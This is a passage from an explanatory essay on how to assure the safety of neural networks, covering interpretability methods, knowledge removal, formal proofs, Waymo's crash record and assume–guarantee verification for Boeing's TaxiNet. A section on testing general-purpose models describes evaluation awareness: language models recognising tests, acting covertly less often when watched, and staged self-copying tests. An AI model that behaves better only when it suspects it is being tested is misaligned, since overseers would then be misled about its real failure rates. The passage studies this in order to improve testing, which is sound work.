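x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to make this total as small as possible:

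‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term penalises a poor copy of x. The sum penalises activity in f, so only a few entries are above zero for any given text. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Each entry of f is a feature, which researchers name by reading the texts that activate it most.

A copy of a network's activations rebuilt from separate features always loses some information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with a copy rebuilt from 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after a tenth of its training.

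An autoencoder shows what a network represents at one point, but not how it got there. A transcoder imitates a computation instead. It takes the input to a layer's MLP, the block that processes each word separately, and predicts the block's output through a sparse list of features. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model reaches its answer to one prompt:

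1. They run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active.
2. They hold the attention pattern fixed, meaning how much each word draws on each earlier word. Each feature then affects later features in simple proportion to its activity.
3. They multiply each feature's activity by the strength of its connection to each later feature. A feature with activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
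4. They discard the weak contributions, which leaves a graph running from the words of the prompt to the answer.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, credit this method with finding circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models. They also note that it does not fully explain attention patterns, and that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for every prompt. The second weakness matters a great deal for assurance, because an attribution graph shows only what reached a part on one prompt, not everything that could reach it.

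### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues object that an autoencoder or transcoder is a different function from the network it describes, so its features are hard to relate to the network's weights. They split the weights themselves into pieces. For example, if a layer doubles its first input and triples its second, its weights are the sum of a doubling piece and a tripling piece. Whenever the second input is zero, a researcher can delete the tripling piece without changing the output.

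Real networks do not divide so neatly, so researchers have to search for the pieces. Much the same group, first at Apollo Research and then at Goodfire, has developed three methods since 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains that the first method used a great deal of memory because each piece was as large as the whole network. The method in that paper uses much smaller pieces, each of which responds to one pattern of activity and produces another. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it also replaced a fixed rule for choosing the active pieces with a learned estimate of which ones matter.

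The newest method, adversarial parameter decomposition, has four steps that training repeats together:

1. The program writes each weight matrix as a sum of small pieces plus a remainder, which it tries to keep close to zero.
2. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each word of text, from 0 to 1.
3. The program shrinks the unimportant pieces by varying amounts. It picks some of the amounts at random and others by searching for whatever would damage the output most.
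4. It adjusts the pieces so that the output survives this treatment, and so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

Step 3 detects pieces whose effects cancel out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Deleting both changes nothing, so a weaker test would classify both as unimportant. Deleting only one shifts the output by 3, so the method has to classify both as important.

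Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than any commercial chatbot. It produced about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each word. With all the pieces but without the remainder, the model did as well as the original had after 82% of its training. This figure fell to 27% when they shrank the unimportant pieces at random, and to between 8% and 12% when they kept only the important pieces.

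The search for damaging deletions gave a more worrying result. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the deletions moved the output probabilities from the original, where zero means no change. The measure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, when they describe the decomposition as "clearly not at all robust". They also argue that complete robustness would not be desirable. An engineer would still have to decide how hard to search before accepting that a piece does not matter.

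With the same number of active parts, the pieces reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately than transcoders did, partly because the pieces had been trained on the final output and the transcoders on copying each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both on the same objectives, the pieces no longer had a clear lead, although they did better on objectives they had not been trained on. As a proof of concept, the team also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

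### Splitting a network for a safety case

In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (2020), Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels of the car-parts maker Continental start from the claim that the effort of arguing for a network's safety grows exponentially with its size. Several small networks should therefore be easier to justify than one large one. They propose training a network as usual, cutting it where its intermediate results mean something to a person, and using the parts in the safety case. In a self-driving car, the cut might separate the description of the surroundings from the planning of a path.

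In one proposed workflow, engineers first identify the concepts the network has learned and delete its weak connections. They then locate a boundary between the part that describes the scene and the part that interprets it, and split the network there. Finally, they test each part, retrain it if necessary, and assess its safety.

Schwalbe and Schels tested the search for concepts on a network that recognised 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. For each digit on the speed-limit signs, they trained a simple detector to find the digit's position from the network's intermediate activations. The score was the area where the predicted and true positions overlapped, divided by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. For the digit 3, the best set-up averaged 0.47 and several scored below 0.05. The network evidently held some information about the digit,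 but the detectors located it only roughly, and Schwalbe and Schels did not go on to split the network.

Engineers splitting a network would also have to decide what information passes between the halves. If only the named concepts pass, the interface resembles Mobileye's sensing state, and the second half loses any unnamed information it relied on. If all the activations pass, engineers have the same trouble as with the untranslated numbers in GM's design.

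### Training a network with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks whose parts should be easier to find. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections.

The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end text with a single or a double quotation mark. To isolate the circuit for a task, they learned which units they could freeze at their average value while keeping the error below a set limit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy. Freezing only the units in the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

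The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quoted text is about to end, the attention mechanism uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Gao and colleagues used a network's circuit for closing Python lists to predict a kind of failure, which they then confirmed. In Python, a list inside another list has to end with two square brackets. The network records each opening bracket and averages this signal over all the text so far. In a simplified example, a nested list with two opening brackets among 10 items of text gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate them. In a nested list of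 40 items, however, the average is only 0.05, and the network should wrongly close it as a flat list. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. Engineers use knowledge of a design in the same way, to work out where a part will fail before anyone sees it fail.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. At a fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights. Explaining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day.

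Researchers are also trying to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing network, with translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, that network became much more likely to use the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of a sparse model's nonzero weights one at a time, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary network.

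### Confining knowledge to chosen parameters

Developers can also decide before training where a network will store a particular kind of knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced a method that blocks some of the weight updates a training example would normally cause, so that text about viruses, for example, changes only the weights the developer has set aside for it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the network learned to work without them. They trained the model normally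 on the remaining articles, then set the reserved weights to zero.

When they then retrained the model on biology, it needed 92 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text to match a model that had kept its biology knowledge. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million, which suggests that the procedure had mostly hidden the knowledge. Routing reduced training efficiency by about 5 or 6%.

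The method is less affected by labelling mistakes than leaving out the dangerous text is. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The unreserved weights learned about as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

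Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, put the chosen knowledge in separate modules. Each layer has a core block and several small additional blocks, one for each restricted subject, and the layer's output is the sum of whichever blocks are switched on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

E₁ is the core, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. After a single training run, a developer could give virologists a version with the virology module and everyone else a version without it.

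Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability by how much of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well. Their small model trained on children's stories scored 0.95 on the subjects they kept, against 0.96 for models trained only on the permitted text. On stories about deadlines, a subject they switched off, it scored 0.61, against 0.65 for a model that had never seen such stories. Both of these last scores are well above zero because a model can learn most of what it needs for a story about a deadline from other stories. The team also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, some on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and found that switching off a subject's module still closely matched leaving that subject's text out of training.

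Both methods require a new training run, but in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from finished mixture-of-experts models. These models divide each layer into many blocks called experts and use a router to send each token to a few of them. Jin, Ma and colleagues identify the experts used more for dangerous text than for general text and add copies of them to the model. Further training adjusts only the copies on dangerous text and only the originals on general text, and teaches the router to separate the two kinds of text. They then delete the copies.

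In one model with 35 billion parameters, deleting these parts lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. Some dangerous knowledge stayed in the original weights, so Jin and colleagues also applied a light unlearning procedure. When they then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary text, its hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best rival unlearning method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the deletion removed most, but not all, of the measured knowledge.

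### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

All these measurements come from tests on samples. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of how a network works to prove a lower limit on its accuracy over every possible input. Each proof combines a program that calculates a number b from the network's weights with a mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of calculation the program does.

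Their networks had one attention layer and the simple task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The team found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copy whichever number gets the most attention.

The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must be right on the rest. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the largest possible error from whatever the approximations leave out. The team averaged the results over 151 trained networks.

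| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check fewer combinations, assuming the worst about the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the network made the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by fewer than five percentage points. The next step made the proof only 16 times shorter again and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points. The failure rates are also far from those safety engineers need. The true rate is about one in 1,250, which is roughly weak assurance on Bloomfield and Rushby's scale, and the 95.3% proof guarantees only a rate below about one in 21.

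Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle. Each approximation has a small error, and because nobody can explain why the errors don't build up, the proof has to assume that they do. The designers of the imaginary telescope would face a milder form of this problem if they could not rule out links between their errors and had to add up all three allowances in full. In a network the errors also multiply from one stage to the next, so the worst-case bound can become useless within a few steps. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, though such estimates would not be guarantees.

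Researchers have since proved limits for networks that do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) and related mathematical operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs by hand as the bottleneck for larger models. It explores building the proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but leaves a formal proof for the attention part to future work.

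### What a part would need to serve as a component

The circuit for quotation marks is one of the best understood parts of any language model, so it shows what engineers would still need before they could treat part of a network the way they treat an actuator.

They would need a requirement that comes from the purpose of the system, not from the circuit's behaviour. They can easily write one for this circuit: the text must end with the same mark that opened it. Holding a feature to a requirement is much harder when researchers have named it by reading examples, because the name is only their best guess at what the feature does.

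Engineers would also have to verify the circuit over a stated range of inputs, as they verify the actuator over a range of oil pressures. Gao and colleagues tested it mainly on text written for the task. Some of the circuit's units kept exactly the same meaning in the model's general training text, and others did not.

The engineers would then have to account for everything else that can affect the circuit. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The engineers would have to show that the other 32 never change the answer within the stated range. For the list-closing circuit, the number of connections is about 1,500. In one respect this is easier than on a spacecraft, because a network's weights are a complete list of its connections, while nobody can be certain of having listed every influence on a spacecraft. But in an ordinary network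 nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the list is too long to be of much use.

Finally, the results would have to remain valid when other parts of the network change. A developer could freeze the circuit's weights and forbid new connections to it, but further training could still change the signals it receives through existing connections. The modules that Roland and colleagues build offer more protection. If a developer retrained the virology module and froze everything else, the version of the network without that module would not change and its earlier test results would still apply, though the version with the module would need new tests.

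## The case for judging the system only as a whole

Testers can also ignore the inside of a network. They run the finished system in the conditions it will meet, count its failures, and compare the count with a limit or with the record of whatever the system would replace. People accept this kind of evidence elsewhere. Examiners license drivers without studying their brains, and doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it relieves pain, although researchers still disagree about how it works.

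A road test of a complete car includes every interaction between its cameras, software and brakes, even those nobody documented. This fits the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system. Testers don't need to know the correct value of each number passed between layers, because they only have to see whether the car crashed. They also don't have to assume that failures are nearly independent, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do, because the crash count includes the effects of failures that happen together. Whole-system testing may also be hard to avoid for large networks. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), methods for proving a network robust cover only narrow kinds of attack and don't scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on testing.

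Some developers of driving systems add that nobody can write down what good driving is. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who says the company used to prefer a modular approach because it was "so much easier to debug". Tesla moved to an end-to-end design after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a programmer who wants a car to slow down near a child on the pavement has to choose a speed for every distance, while a network can learn to slow down from recordings of careful drivers. Another developer, Wayve, trains a single model for the entire driving task and argues that it adapts more easily to new cities. If nobody can write the rules for good driving, developers can't divide them among modules and have to judge the driving itself.

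### The record of a driverless fleet

The best evidence for this approach comes from Waymo's robotaxis. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

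| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

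The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The confidence intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. They come from applying a standard formula for rare events to those counts, treating the human rate as exact.

The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it depends on only three crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of this row if it cannot obtain the police report, and three more such crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. For the all-injuries figure, Waymo raises the human rate because the US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

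The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, independently reached a similar result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles on the same kinds of road from 2021 to 2024. Because companies had to report even tiny scrapes, the researchers read each incident's description and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, it is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

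Deciding which incidents a person would report is subjective, although Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful ones as crashes. Waymo supplied the mileage. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains why fewer people got hurt. The sample was also too small to judge safety around cyclists. Waymo had three crashes with them, for a ratio of 1.19 and an interval of 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars could have been much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's record over more miles gives a clearer result, with nine crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65.

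Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet safe, because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They also say the results may not apply to new cities or other companies. IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

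### What the record measures

Waymo's software is only partly end to end. *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model whose components pass each other embeddings, which are lists of numbers that get their meaning from training. Training can adjust all the components together. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. GM's design similarly combines readable and unreadable signals.

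Waymo (2026) describes a separate AI-based guard in the car that monitors every path the driving software proposes. The company calls this layer "non-negotiable" and says that a network going straight from pixels to steering commands risks failures that are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate".

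The strongest whole-system record therefore belongs to Waymo, which rejects pure end-to-end driving. Its crash counts cannot show how much of the safety comes from the network, the guard, or the remote staff who advise a car in unclear situations. Passengers don't need that breakdown, but a developer who hopes to match Waymo's record without a guard would need it and would also have to build a new record.

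### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result about deaths alone. To see why, suppose a system fails at random, λ times per hour on average. Its chance of getting through n hours without a failure is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

If λ is large, a clean test would be a rare piece of luck. Testers who want 95% confidence rule out every λ that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate they cannot rule out:

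λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, testers need three billion hours without a failure. Running continuously, one machine would take about 342,000 years, and 1,000 machines would take about 342. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half.

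Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's total is now just short of 275 million miles, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million.

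| Claim, with 95% confidence | Experience needed without a single such event |
|---|---|
| Serious-injury crashes no more common than among human drivers on Waymo's streets | 14 million miles |
| Deaths no more common than the US average that Kalra and Paddock used | 275 million miles |
| Deaths 10 times rarer than that average | 2.75 billion miles |
| Deaths 100 times rarer | 27.5 billion miles |
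| Aircraft failures that prevent safe flight rarer than one per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Whole-system measurement can show that a large fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do, but it cannot yet show that the fleet is 100 or 1,000 times safer, the level Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand.

### Adding knowledge of the design

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the argument with conservative Bayesian inference, which combines a clean test with what engineers already believe about the system. Let θ be their confidence, before testing, that the system contains no fault that could cause the failure. If it does contain one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next m hours is

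P = (1 − θ) e^(−λn) (1 − e^(−λm)) / [θ + (1 − θ) e^(−λn)]

Nobody knows λ, so the engineers use the value that makes P largest. That value corresponds to a fault rare enough to have escaped the test but common enough to show up soon afterwards.

| Confidence before testing that the system has no such fault | Worst-case chance of failure in the next n hours | In the next 10n hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
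| 50% | 17% | 40% |
| 10% | 52% | 84% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the rule that if engineers are 95% confident at the start that a system is free of faults, and it then runs for n hours without failure, they can expect it to run for another 10n. They reduce the testing further by making smaller claims at first, a method called bootstrapping. A new aircraft type might fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. Each year's safe flying then supports the claim for the next year, when more aircraft are in service. The safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises bootstrapping when developers base it only on testing and accumulated experience. He accepts it when they have good reason at the start to think the system is free of faults, but points out that the first users still take a greater risk than later ones.

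The starting confidence has to come from examining the design, which people who judge a system only as a whole decline to do. Examining a large network might not help much anyway. The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, so θ for such a network should be close to zero. Engineers could have high confidence in a simple guard, but they would be relying on knowledge of one part of the system.

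### When a record remains valid

A clean record supports a prediction only if the future resembles the past. Waymo's current cities get little snow, so the fleet's record provides very little evidence about its safety in Minneapolis. The National Academies also warn about patterns that hold in the test data but not elsewhere. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If the test photographs had the same pattern, it would have scored well and then failed on a bear in summer. New kinds of object also appear in places the developers have covered, and earlier records do not include them.

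Testers can estimate a failure rate by counting failures only if the failures are tolerable. A city can accept a few minor collisions while Waymo's record grows, as it does with human drivers. But testers can't estimate the rate of a disaster this way if a single one would end the test.

The system also changes with each software release. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too few for a firm conclusion about any one. Studies of automatic emergency braking likewise combine data from several manufacturers. If the count restarted with every release, each release served for six weeks, and the fleet drove five million miles a week, each release would have 30 million miles. Human drivers would have about 113 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 20, so a seriously worse release would soon be obvious. But if a release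 had no serious injuries, testers could conclude only that its serious-injury rate was less than about half the human one. If it had no deaths, its death rate could still be nine times the US average.

Combining data from different releases assumes that the new ones are at least as good as the old. The record gives some support for this. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, with an interval of 87% to 99%. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles since, and the reduction for the whole period is still 96%. But an average over several years could hide one bad release, particularly a recent one.

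Updates also repair faults. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and fixing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even when some repairs are imperfect. An update can therefore make a car safer while leaving its makers with less direct evidence of how safe it is.

Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, without using the road record. It evaluates the release against set criteria and writes a safety case, for which it breaks down the possible hazards along several dimensions. The crash statistics then show whether that process worked.

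### Testing general-purpose models

A popular chatbot has far more conversations than a robotaxi fleet has journeys, so its developer has plenty of trials, but their outcomes are harder to judge. A car's sensors record a collision, but when a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, often nobody notices. Users also change what they ask, and some deliberately search for requests that make the chatbot misbehave.

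The 3/n bound covers only the kinds of request that testers sample, so it doesn't apply when an attacker invents a kind they hadn't thought of. Suppose testers send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would answer fewer than one in 1,000 similar requests. If users send a million such requests in a year, the bound allows up to 1,000 answers. Even a low average rate may be too high if the answers explain how to make a weapon, since one answer may be enough to cause serious harm.

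Some systems also behave differently during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. It also found evidence that models acted covertly less often when they were aware of being tested.

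Suppose a model misbehaves on one task in 100 when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers measure a failure rate of 0.98%. If it recognises 20.6%, they measure 0.79%, which is still a useful estimate. If it recognises 99%, they measure 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate. Recognition therefore has little effect on the measured average until it becomes very common.

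The average can mislead if the model recognises some kinds of test more often than others. A staged chance to copy itself to another computer probably looks less like normal work than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If the model recognises nearly all the tests of dangerous behaviour and few of the routine ones, its measured failure rate will be roughly right for routine work but far too low for dangerous cases. Researchers also measure awareness largely from what a model writes in its reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

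Developers can build more realistic tests from records of real use, and they can monitor a model after release, when it is no longer in a staged test. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. Monitoring after release gives the closest equivalent to Waymo's record, but it finds failures only after they happen.

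## Whether a learned component can be held to a written specification

Verification by parts needs a written account of what a network should do, whereas counting crashes does not, because everyone recognises a crash. People disagree first about whether anyone can write such an account. Mobileye's engineers write one for each module, while Bloomfield and Rushby would write one for the guard and none for the network. Researchers working on an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway have instead tried to work out the network's requirement from the rest of the system.

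### Contracts and the assume–guarantee rule

The actuator's guarantee, which holds for any pump that supplies the agreed pressure, is an example of a contract. Computer scientists join contracts together with the assume–guarantee rule. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write its simplest form like this:

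⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩

⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩

therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

M₁ and M₂ are the two parts of a system, P is the property the whole system must have, and A is what M₁ assumes about its surroundings. The top line means that M₁ guarantees P in any system where A holds. The next line means that M₂ guarantees A unconditionally, since "true" stands for an assumption that always holds. The symbol ∥ joins two parts that run together and interact through their interface. If both lines hold, the joined system has P, and nobody needs to analyse it as a whole.

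For the rocket, M₁ is the actuator, P is the property that it pushes with the required force, A is the assumption that the oil arrives within the agreed pressure range, and M₂ is the pump. A real pump's guarantee also depends on assumptions, for instance about its electricity supply, so engineers apply the rule again to the pump and the power system.

Engineers have to be careful when the guarantees for two parts depend on each other. Suppose a pump is guaranteed to deliver the right pressure as long as the actuator does not leak, and the actuator is guaranteed not to leak as long as the pressure is right. A system with the wrong pressure and a leaking actuator violates neither guarantee. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, note that sound rules for such cases use induction, for example over time. Each part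 is guaranteed to meet its specification at the next moment if the other has met its own so far, and engineers check separately that both meet their specifications at the start.

Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for M₁, the brakes and the vehicle, is easy to write. Whenever the network reports red, the car stops within three seconds. The network's contract is to report red whenever the light is red. But the network receives an image, so its contract must say "whenever the image shows a red light", and nobody has a formula for which images do. The number of possible 1,000 by 600 pixel camera images has more than four million digits.

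Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu suggest covering part of this space by grouping training images that lie close together and share a label, then using a solver to prove that the network gives the same label to every possible image in the surrounding region. A guard takes over for images outside all the regions. The proof does not show that the label is correct for every image in a region, which remains a hypothesis based on how densely the known examples are packed.

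### Deriving the requirement for TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a neural network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It takes an image from a camera on the aircraft and outputs the distance from the centre line in metres and the angle of the nose in degrees. An ordinary controller uses these two numbers to steer. Boeing supplied two safety properties, which require the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

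Păsăreanu and colleagues put the controller and the aircraft's movement in M₁, because engineers can model both by established means. M₂ is the camera and the network. They did not try to describe a correct reading of an image. They asked which readings M₁ could tolerate, and had a program find out:

1. It checked M₁ with perfect readings and found no violation, so any later violation had to come from perception.
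2. It let the readings take any value at all, however wrong, and traced every sequence that ended in a violation.
3. It worked backwards from each violation to the last reading that could have prevented it.
4. It forbade those readings and allowed all the others.

The weakest assumption rules out every network that could take the aircraft off the taxiway in the model, and no others.

The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, with the centre strip reaching 2.7 metres to either side of the line. It also divides the nose angle into left, straight and right, with boundaries at just under 12 degrees. The network can then give nine readings, but the controller has only three commands, so several readings lead to the same command. An aircraft that is on the right and pointing right has to turn left at once. The controller will also turn it left if the network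 reads it as on the right and pointing straight, or in the centre and pointing right. The network may therefore misjudge either the position or the angle by one category, but not both.

Starting from the centre line, the aircraft can reach seven situations without breaking a rule. The next table lists the safe commands in each. The last column combines these with error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues measured for the network on 11,108 images from Boeing. The calculation follows their assumption that mistakes about position and angle are independent.

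| Where the aircraft really is | Safe commands | Chance that the network's reading causes an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | Any | 0% |
| Centre, pointing left | No turn, or right | 0.2% |
| Centre, pointing right | No turn, or left | 10.4% |
| Left, pointing straight | No turn, or right | 1.4% |
| Right, pointing straight | No turn, or left | 12.1% |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 2.9% |
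| Right, pointing right | Left | 25.7% |

The second column is a written specification for a network whose input is photographs. Engineers derived it from the taxiway's width and the aircraft's handling, much as they derived the pump's pressure range from the force on the engine. They could have done this before anyone trained the network. A test engineer can check whether the network meets the specification on any image for which the aircraft's true position is known. Boeing uses such specifications to help work out its requirements for networks.

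TaxiNet does not meet the specification. It reads the angle correctly in 95.7% of images taken with the nose pointing left, but in only 51.6% of those with the nose pointing right. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, suggest that the camera's position may be the reason.

### Checking the assumption while the aircraft moves

Nobody can prove the second line of the rule for TaxiNet, that M₂ always guarantees A, because the proof would require a mathematical description of the camera and of every kind of weather. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* calls formal verification here "difficult (impossible?)" and proposes monitoring the assumption instead. A monitor checks the network's output and puts the aircraft into a safe state, such as a stop, as soon as the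 output violates the assumption.

The monitor can't observe the aircraft's true position, which is why the system needs a network. So Păsăreanu and colleagues built a second assumption that refers only to the sequence of readings. This works because the aircraft starts from a known position and the model specifies where each command takes it. If the first reading makes the controller turn right, the aircraft must now be on the right and pointing right, and the next reading has to produce a left turn.

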